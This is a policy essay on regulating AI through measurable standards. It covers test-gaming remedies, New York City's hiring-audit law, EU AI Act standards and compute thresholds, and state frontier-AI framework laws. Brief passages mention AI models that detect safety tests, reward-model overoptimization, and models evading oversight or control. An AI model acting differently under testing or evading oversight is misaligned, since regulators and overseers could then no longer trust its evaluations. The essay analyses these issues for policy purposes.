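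According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software monitored signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running, and turned the emission controls fully on only when these matched the laboratory procedure. Because the procedure was fixed and public, Volkswagen's engineers knew exactly what to look for, as Company B did with its 1,000 published questions.

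The European Union added tests on real roads in 2017. Traffic, hills and weather make these tests less predictable, so the EU at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. The looser limit was partly a concession to manufacturers, but some allowance is hard to avoid when test conditions vary. AI regulators face a further difficulty because some models detect safety tests without anyone programming them to do so.

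### Remedies and what they cost

A company can't train its model on test questions that are kept secret. A regulator can test human reviewers the same way by mixing items with known answers into their normal work. But secrecy is easily lost when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can record every question during the first test. The regulator therefore needs either a sealed copy of the model or a constant supply of new questions.

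With a small secret test, some models that meet the standard will also fail by chance. If a model gives bad answers 8 percent of the time and the limit is 10 percent, it will fail a 300-question test about 9 percent of the time. A company whose model fails will want to see the questions and argue that some were unfair, and a court will probably sympathize. The regulator could publish the subjects and the pass mark in advance and release the questions after each test, but it would then have to pay for new questions each time.

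Rotating measures would work against companies that have tuned their practices to last year's figure. The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the effect of replacing the reward model k times along the way. Under simplifying assumptions they had not tested, the gold score rises by:

b × d × log k

Going from one reward model to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each replacement soon adds less. Replacement also doesn't reduce ordinary noise, which lowers a instead. Every change makes it harder for a regulator to compare results from year to year, and there is less evidence that each new measure works. Changing only the questions, as China's service standard requires every month, takes less work but leaves the list of risks unchanged.

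Combining several measures helps if their errors are unrelated. When the true value and the noise vary equally, the multiplier is 0.5 for one measure and 0.8 for an average of four with independent noise. But dropping the hard items would raise both agreement and the sampled pass rate, so averaging those two figures protects little against it. It is better to pair figures where gaming one worsens the other, such as agreement and the share of discarded items. Majka and El-Mhamdi see promise in combining measures but leave it to future work. Aouad and colleagues cite research on combining reward models, including a paper whose title states that such combinations "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Using more figures also adds paperwork, and someone has to decide what happens when they conflict.

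In unannounced checks, inspectors would draw their own sample of approved items and judge them again before seeing the company's verdicts. The company would find it much harder to tidy the sample in advance and would have to behave well on ordinary days too. These checks are expensive because inspectors need to know the subject and may see confidential data. Inspectors will also disagree with honest reviewers. In a sample of 200 items from the company with 92.6 percent agreement, an inspector as good as its annotators would disagree with them about 15 times, so 15 disagreements can't count as a violation.

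All four remedies reduce legal certainty, which would probably hurt small companies without compliance lawyers most. A law could keep most of that certainty by publishing the duty and the pass mark while keeping the questions, the sample and the date of the visit secret. Speed limits work in a similar way, since drivers know the limit but not where the police are waiting. If the measure itself is secret or changes without notice, a company can't know what the law requires of it, so a bad result should at most lead to an investigation. Investigations are slower than automatic fines and need more of the regulator's staff.

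## New York City's mandatory bias audits for hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an outside auditor check it for bias every year. It is one of the few AI audit mandates whose results researchers have measured. The law covers tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote, unlike Illinois's audit requirement, which applies to developers of frontier models.

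The City Council passed the law in late 2021 and left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which postponed enforcement twice while it wrote the rules. An employer must hire an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the tool, post a summary of the audit results on its website, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Applicants may ask for a human review instead, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability.

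The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. It describes the hope behind the law as being that applicants would use the published audits to make informed choices, which would push employers and software vendors towards fairer tools.

### What the audit measures

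The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors calculate these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability.

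Local Law 144 sets no passing score. Under the federal hiring guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a test harms a group, but this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and the city's law doesn't adopt it. Employers also don't have to act on a bad result, according to DCWP guidance summarized in Mondaq's *New York City Releases New Guidance* (2023). An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though it might violate other discrimination laws.

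For tools that give scores, the ratio can also fail to reflect whom the employer selects. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, the selection rates are 18 percent for men and 2 percent for women, a ratio of 0.11. Gerchick and colleagues criticize the audits for relying on metrics that don't match how employers use the tools.

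Auditors may also pool the records of several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem completely:

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Employer Y | 25 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 75 of 200 | 75 of 200 | 1.0 |

Both employers could post the pooled result. According to Mondaq, the city's rules let an employer rely on an audit that uses other employers' records if the employer also gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool. X and Y would both meet the first condition. The summary has to explain where the data came from, but Gerchick and colleagues list opaque pooling among the main defects of the audits they read.

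Pooling can also make fair employers look biased. Suppose X selects half of its applicants from each group and Y selects a tenth. If 160 people from group A apply to X and 40 to Y, while 40 people from group B apply to X and 160 to Y, the pooled selection rates are 42 percent for group A and 18 percent for group B, a ratio of 0.43.

Missing data causes a similar problem, because some applicants don't give their sex or race, and DCWP doesn't let auditors fill the gaps with inferred data. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women and 10 of 50 people who didn't give their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.9, but if all 50 were women, it would be 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios for tools in their sample could often fall below four-fifths, depending on the sex or race of the applicants with missing data.

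### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

Five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found that 18 employers (about 5 percent) had posted audit reports and 13 (about 3 percent) had posted notices to applicants.

This doesn't show that the other 95 percent broke the law. Some may not use such software. Others may have sent their notices by email, put the audit on an obscure page, or decided that the law didn't cover their tool. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't call a missing audit a violation because they don't know whether the employer had to publish one.

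Whether the law covers a tool depends largely on how the employer uses it. DCWP's rules cover a score, ranking or similar output only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. If an employer weights the software's score at 40 percent, an interview at 30 percent and a writing sample at 30 percent, the law applies. If the employer changes the weights to 35, 35 and 30, the law no longer applies because the score doesn't outweigh the interview, even though the score has nearly as much influence as before. Applicants can't see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's conclusion that it doesn't apply.

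The published results mostly looked good. Of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample, 96 percent were above 0.8, according to Gerchick and colleagues. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the high ratios. Employers with bad results may have kept them private. If 60 of 100 employers had good ratios, and 20 of those 60 published their audits but only one of the other 40 did, 95 percent of the published audits would look good.

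Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found more audits. Their team of six spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and located 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't measure violations. DCWP keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so applicants often could not have compared results to see whether a tool had become fairer.

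In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) studied the law from the auditors' perspective by interviewing 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. The interviewees said it was very difficult to get data. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but most employers lease their software from vendors, who control the model and its training data. People also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, and experiments in other fields have tested how this arrangement affects honesty.

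Groves and colleagues also concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered themselves exempt. That conclusion relies partly on the views of auditors, who would profit from a broader law. But the wording of the rules supports it, since an employer can fall outside the law by changing a few percentage points in a formula.

### What the state's auditors found

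In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP checked 32 companies and found one problem, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The state's auditors found 17 potential violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. A single company may account for several of the potential violations.

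All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. DCWP was therefore checking the employers that were easiest to check, and it apparently still missed most of the problems. It also couldn't learn anything from this review about employers that had posted nothing. To find possible violators among those, the state's auditors searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for the names of companies that sell or use such tools.

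The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had relied mostly on complaints from the public, but applicants can't complain about a tool they have never heard of. Those who do know about it may still struggle to file a complaint. When the state's auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information line, most of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

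DCWP testified to the City Council that it had not received many complaints about the law and would take an "education-first approach". It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because employers decide whether they are covered and the agency waits for complaints, so there would be little evidence either way.

Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own. The Comptroller's office concluded that the agency may do so but rarely does. DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations fully and one partially, including better handling of complaints and closer review of the audits. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, and it would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state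 had found. It cited limited resources.

### Which faults came from acting too early

Some of the law's problems fit the worry about premature standardization. The city required independent audits of hiring algorithms when such auditing was a new business and the field had not yet agreed on what makes an auditor independent or competent. The law's definition of a covered tool is also becoming outdated. It requires a "simplified output" such as a score or ranking, so it might not cover a language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant, even if the recruiter reads nothing else.

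The impact ratio is different because employers had used it for decades before the city required it. It is a well-established but narrow measure, and the rules on medians and pooling make it less informative.

Most of the damage seems to have come from the law's scope and enforcement. Even if the Council had prescribed a perfect audit, the 373 employers for which the students found no report could still have decided that the law didn't apply to them. More years of research on auditing would not have created a public register, made 311 operators forward complaints to the right agency, or extended the city's authority over vendors based elsewhere. The limits of that authority are one reason the law places the duty on employers.

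Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation can cost at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit with a ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered protection to employers who publish a bad result because a local law requires it.

In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to recognize expressly that a hiring practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The amendment probably makes it riskier for an employer to publish an unfavorable audit, but also riskier to leave its tool's effects unmeasured, since it can lose a discrimination case over effects it never measured.

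A pass mark might not help. If the law required a ratio of 0.8, an employer at 0.6 would have even more reason to look for a favorable pool of data, or to lower the score's weight until the law no longer applied. A pass mark would make more sense after the city closed both loopholes.

### What the law made possible

A defender of the law can fairly say that it produced much of the evidence its critics use. Wright and colleagues, who are among those critics, acknowledge that it created a market for auditors and made more information about employers' tools public. Gerchick and colleagues turned the audits into an open dataset, with code for analyzing future ones. After trying to use what employers had published, they recommended changes such as a central archive and a standard format. Some audit firms have also proposed improvements to the rules.

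Waiting for the field to mature might not have worked either. Few employers would have paid for an audit that nobody required and that could help someone sue them, so auditors would have had little practice and researchers little to study.

But Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Posted audits may also give false comfort. When enforcement began, some news outlets told readers that companies now had to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", and Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and vendors also made the audits sound more complete than they are. An employer that presents a pooled ratio as proof of fairness comes close to safety-washing, even if it has followed every rule.

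### Enforcement in 2026

At the start of 2026, DCWP looked unlikely to do much more. In March, one of its officials told the City Council that a complaint took six months to become an investigation, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani's Regulatory War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch* (2026). The mayor's preliminary budget would have cut the agency's funding by 8.5 percent.

By November the outlook for enforcement had improved. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to DCWP's staff of 450. The agency has also set up a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. On October 1, DCWP and two other city agencies declared that companies remain responsible for violations even if they relied on an algorithm, according to Legal 500's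 *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). Later that month, DCWP proposed adding the same principle to its consumer protection rules.

None of the cases that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has publicized in 2026 appears to rest on Local Law 144. The best-known, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay. However, the law firm WilmerHale includes Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

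The POWER Act, a bill the mayor announced in October, would let individuals and nonprofits sue companies over unfair or unlawful practices. Local Law 144 gives applicants no such right, and it isn't yet clear whether the bill would cover a missing bias audit. Even if it did, applicants would first have to find out that an employer used a covered tool. DCWP is better placed to do this, because its commissioner can issue subpoenas and its new data scientists could check how much weight an employer gives its software. To do so, it would have to reverse its decision not to look for violations until someone complains.

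## The European Union's AI Act and its late technical standards

New York City's law specified the ratio that auditors had to calculate, but the European Union's AI Act, which covers far more kinds of systems, leaves most such details to technical standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for those standards to be ready by April 2025. In October 2026 only one of them had legal effect, and the EU had postponed the duties that the standards were meant to explain.

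### How the design works

Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI for listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI in products that EU law already regulates for safety, such as medical devices. Companies that provide these systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the requirements as deliberately open-ended. For example, data must have "appropriate statistical properties", and the company has to work out what is appropriate for its product.

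Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to turn such phrases into instructions. The European Commission sends them a request, a committee of experts writes a draft, national standards bodies collect comments on it, and CEN and CENELEC publish the final text. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied, submits a reference to it for publication in the EU's Official Journal.

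Only that reference creates the presumption of conformity, which means that a company following the standard is assumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The presumption doesn't determine whether the company is liable for damages. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 organizations that develop AI, calls harmonized standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance.

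The presumption of conformity is valuable enough that the British standards body, BSI, advertised it early. On July 23, 2026, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) promoted the first AI Act standard as providing the presumption, nearly 12 weeks before the Official Journal published the reference that created it.

### From the first request to the first standard

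The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, based on a draft of the law and more than a year before the Act took effect. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the original deadline as April 2025. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC warned of significant delays, and they missed the deadline.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request with a new one for the same ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The new deadline for the standards was August 31, 2025, ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC had two months to submit an updated work plan, so it was due about a week before the standards themselves. They missed the August 31 deadline too.

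In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures, and set the last quarter of 2026 as the new target. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft approved at the comment stage could skip the final vote, and the drafters would not address the comments until the next edition. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. In September, the technical board had also postponed proposals for new AI standards outside the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

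One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, then moved quickly. When it went out for comment on October 30, 2025, its catalog entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, still listed a publication date of January 2027. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it gained legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard deals with governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The standard corresponds to Article 17 of the Act, so a company that follows it gets no presumption that its system meets the Act's requirements for accuracy or human oversight.

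Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a Luxembourg government sheet, lists 18 documents published by the committee and 35 in development, but the published ones include background reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The risk management standard matters far more. Work on it began in April 2024, according to the German standards body DIN, and two and a half years later it was still a draft, open for public comment until November 11 (DIN, 2026).

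By then the EU had changed the law with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses were due to apply. It postponed those duties by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028.

The Omnibus cites late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The Commission also missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*.

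### Why the drafting was hard

Pouget and Zuhdi show how precise the Commission can be in other fields. Its specification for medical tests that detect infections such as HIV sets out how many experiments to run, who should administer the test, which results to record and which thresholds to meet, so a manufacturer can tell whether its test passes.

Technical standards are hard to write for machine learning. Engineers can break ordinary software into simple parts, check each one and check how they work together. A trained model has no such parts, so engineers have to test the whole system, and the tests may not reveal how it will behave in new situations. When the European Commission's research center assessed eight promising AI standards, it rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and detail.

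A second difficulty is political. Product standards traditionally deal with physical injury, but the AI Act also protects fundamental rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, so someone has to decide how much risk to these rights is acceptable. Pouget and Zuhdi report that standard-setters at CEN and CENELEC are reluctant to do so because they feel they lack the expertise and authority. Consumer and digital rights groups agree that such decisions belong in the democratic process.

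According to DIN, the draft risk management standard requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level. Suppose two companies sell hiring software that wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified men and 20 percent of qualified women. One company's criterion allows a gap of 5 percentage points, and the other's allows 15. The first company has to fix its product and the second can sell it unchanged, though both have followed this part of the standard. A court might still find that the second product discriminates, but only after someone sues.

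The Commission's request also deliberately makes the standards lag behind research. They must reflect the "state of the art", which the request defines as what practitioners accept as good practice, not necessarily the latest experimental work. This sensibly guards against premature standardization. For example, it would have given a committee in 2025 good reason not to prescribe monitoring a model's chain of thought. But it may also keep the best available method out of a standard for years.

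### Standards and benchmarks on different clocks

AI benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, can expire faster than a committee can write about them:

| | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act standards, from first request to first one with legal effect | May 2023 | October 2026 | 41 months |
| Risk management standard, from start of work to end of German comment period | April 2024 | November 2026 | 31 months, still a draft |
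| SWE-bench Verified, from release until OpenAI dropped it | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months |
| OpenAI's recommendation of a successor | February 2026 | July 2026 | 5 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, from launch until Epoch AI called it saturated | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months |

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real faults in software. OpenAI dropped it after an audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit also covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems from the research group Epoch AI, stopped being useful because models solved it. The best score was about 5 percent at launch, and 14 months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version.

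A standard that required a particular score on either test would probably have been obsolete by the time it was published, since even a fast ISO standard takes 18 months. But both benchmarks measure the abilities of the most capable models, which developers are working hard to improve. Many high-risk systems need more ordinary measures. Employers have used the impact ratio since the 1970s, and the share of tumors that a medical scanner misses will matter for as long as doctors use scanners, even if the test images need replacing.

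Process standards can last even longer, because a duty to choose a suitable test and recheck it still applies after any one benchmark becomes obsolete. The Commission's request takes roughly this approach to accuracy. Companies have to select, declare and validate their own measures, and the standards are to add specific ones only where justified. The quality management standard may have come first partly because its drafters didn't have to agree on how accurate a system should be. It has the usual weakness of management-based regulation, in that a company can document every step of a process built around a bad test.

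### Computing thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26

The AI Act does set one important numerical threshold, in its separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Commission has not requested standards for these duties and instead points to a voluntary code of practice. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26.

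A common estimate of the computation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the European threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens needs 1.08 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

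The threshold uses training computation as a proxy for a model's ability, so a model does not suddenly become dangerous by crossing it. Ability is hard to measure, and nobody knows it for certain until training ends, but developers can estimate computation before they start. If methods stay the same, more computation usually produces a more capable model.

However, training methods improve. If they cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using 10^25 after about 2.1 years. They can also train a small model on a large model's answers. The Act's recitals count the computation used to produce those answers, but this is usually far less than the computation used to train the large model.

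Neither law's threshold counts the computing a model uses to reason before it answers, because that reasoning happens after training. Writing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it uses about 2 × 10^16. The extra reasoning may let it solve much harder problems. The thresholds can also include too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross 10^25 operations with models that are far from the frontier.

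In Europe, the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a binding rule it adopts under a power granted in the law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model is an exception. In California, the legislature has to amend SB 53 to change the threshold. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, but the recommendation has no effect by itself.

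### Tools for keeping a rule current

| Tool | Speed | Legal certainty | Democratic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Months | High, since the new rule is binding and public | Parliament or Council can block it but not rewrite it |
| Review clause | Slow if a new law must follow | High, but an outdated rule stays in force meanwhile | Strong if the legislature makes the change |
| Expiry date | Known in advance | Low as the date approaches | Someone has to decide again, though renewal can become routine |
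| Reference to the current edition of a standard | Immediate | Low, since duties change with each revision | Weak, since the publisher can change the law's effect |
| Reference to a dated edition | Slow, since officials must approve each edition | High | Moderate, through officials who answer to elected bodies |

The Omnibus uses delegated acts for thresholds and also for its list of AI types for which outside assessors can apply for authorization. The list puts AI agents under "emerging" technologies, and the Commission may revise it as the technology progresses. This power lasts five years but renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

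The Commission's request for standards has a firmer deadline, February 28, 2027. If important drafts are still unfinished by then, the Commission will have to extend the request or issue a third. The deadline forces that decision, but it doesn't solve the drafters' technical problems.

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year, but a review alone cannot add a ban, which takes a new law. The EU used the Omnibus to add a ban, starting in December 2026, on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to adoption, so ordinary legislation can be fairly quick when a deadline is close.

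Colorado's AI Act, as first passed, referred to the latest version of the NIST framework, so NIST could have changed what companies had to do without a vote in Colorado. The EU refers to a dated edition, EN 18286:2026, and a revision gains a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it. The shortcut of October 2025 is therefore riskier than it looks, because if the drafters leave a serious objection for the next edition, companies can go on using the flawed one, with its presumption, until the Commission acts.

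Public control over the drafting is limited. The European Ombudsman has examined a complaint about the transparency of AI standard-setting and the range of experts on the committee. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognized an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonized standards, though DIN still charges at least €173.40 for a copy of the draft risk management standard.

### Two readings of the delay

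When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, its executive vice president, Henna Virkkunen, said it was "not about backing down from the rules", as TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports. She argued that standards and guidelines had to be in place first.

On a generous reading, the delay kept the EU from adopting bad standards. The standards available in 2024 were vague, and a committee rushing to meet the April 2025 deadline might have produced more like them. A bad harmonized standard can be worse than none, because companies that follow it still get the presumption of conformity.

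There is little evidence that the EU delayed to give the methods time to mature. The Commission called the subject "technically complex and novel" in its 2025 request but allowed only ten weeks. The Omnibus justifies the new dates by the cost of complying without standards and the lack of national authorities, and it doesn't mention the maturity of the methods. CEN and CENELEC responded to the pressure by cutting steps.

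The less generous reading is that people lost protection while companies waited for instructions. If someone applies for a job in January 2027, the software that ranks them doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements. For some products the gap will last much longer than 16 months. A system lawfully on the market before December 2, 2027 stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company with a weak product therefore has a reason to launch it before the new date and leave the design alone.

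TRT World cites media reports that large American and European technology firms had also lobbied Brussels to ease the rules. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks were pleased with the delay.

The loss of protection was only partial, because laws on discrimination and data protection continued to apply, as did the Act's bans on the most harmful practices. Since August 2026, companies have also had to tell customers when they are using a chatbot. In countries without a working authority, the high-risk duties would have gone largely unenforced anyway, much like New York City's audit requirement.

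The strongest criticism is that the EU postponed too much at once. Late standards are a good reason to delay the presumption of conformity, which can't exist without them, but a weaker reason to delay the duties to keep logs and write technical documentation, which a company can meet without a harmonized standard. If those duties had started in August 2026, authorities would have had records to examine by 2027, and the drafters evidence of what works. Companies could object that they might have to redo their logs once the standard appeared, and the burden would be heaviest for small firms. The Omnibus could have dealt with this by accepting any reasonable format until the standard appeared.

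## Laws built on the developers' own safety frameworks

While the EU waited for its technical standards, three American states began regulating the most capable AI models without such standards. California, New York and Illinois require each large developer to publish its own plan for preventing catastrophes and then to follow it. The EU's rules on general-purpose models also rely on developers' plans. Because these laws don't name a method, they can't lock in a bad one the way the hypothetical RLHF law did, but a company can change its duties under them by revising its plan.

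### From company policy to statute

Anthropic published the first of these plans, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI. The state laws call these documents frontier AI frameworks.

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which required annual outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a way to shut models down completely, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and commissioned a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its recommendations on an ethos of "trust but verify". SB 53, which became law in September 2025, dropped all three of those requirements. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the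 Attorney General write further rules, but the legislature removed that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York's first RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, prohibited companies from deploying models that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It also required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Three months later, an amendment that the governor had negotiated with lawmakers replaced its text with one close to California's.

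Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template, to which Illinois added a mandatory audit. Two of the duties California had dropped, the audit and the 72-hour deadline, were back within a year of SB 53.

### What each law requires

The full text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the framework duty to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects. These include:

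- the level of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the company tests for it
- the safeguards it applies, and how it checks them before a release
- its use of outside evaluators
- protection of unreleased models against theft
- its response to safety incidents
- risks from its own internal use of a model, such as a model that gets around oversight.

A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

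SB 53 sets no threshold, test or safeguard of its own. A company could write that it will add safeguards once a model can design a new pandemic virus with no human help. That would be dangerously late, but the company would still have described its approach, as the law requires.

| Law | Duty applies from | Who judges whether the plan is good enough | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
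| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Nobody, though the Attorney General can sue over a missing subject | Publish a plan and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Nobody, though a new state office can add rules | Publish a detailed plan and follow it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2028 | Nobody, though an auditor checks compliance | Publish a plan, follow it and hire an auditor every year |
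| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office | Assess and reduce serious risks, with the Code as one way to show it |

The three state laws go further than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which requires companies to write a plan but not to follow it. None of the three imposes a general duty to be safe. The first version of the RAISE Act came closest, with its ban on deploying dangerous models.

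New York's final version differs from California's in small ways that may matter. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, which gives an official more grounds to reject a vague one. Both laws also require companies to summarize the risks from internal use every three months or on another schedule. In California the company can set that other schedule, but in New York the state office has to agree to it. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the office can also require more reporting.

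The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Ten violations could therefore lead to penalties of up to $10 million in California and $28 million in either of the other states. Those amounts are about 2 percent and 5.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, with just over $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

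According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), the duty to reduce risk in Europe comes from the AI Act itself, and companies sign the voluntary Code of Practice to gain a presumption of compliance. The Code's chapter on safety and security asks companies to justify their criteria for acceptable levels of risk. Companies still set those criteria, but since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluations of a model and request corrections. The three American laws give no state agency comparable powers.

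### How companies influenced the rules

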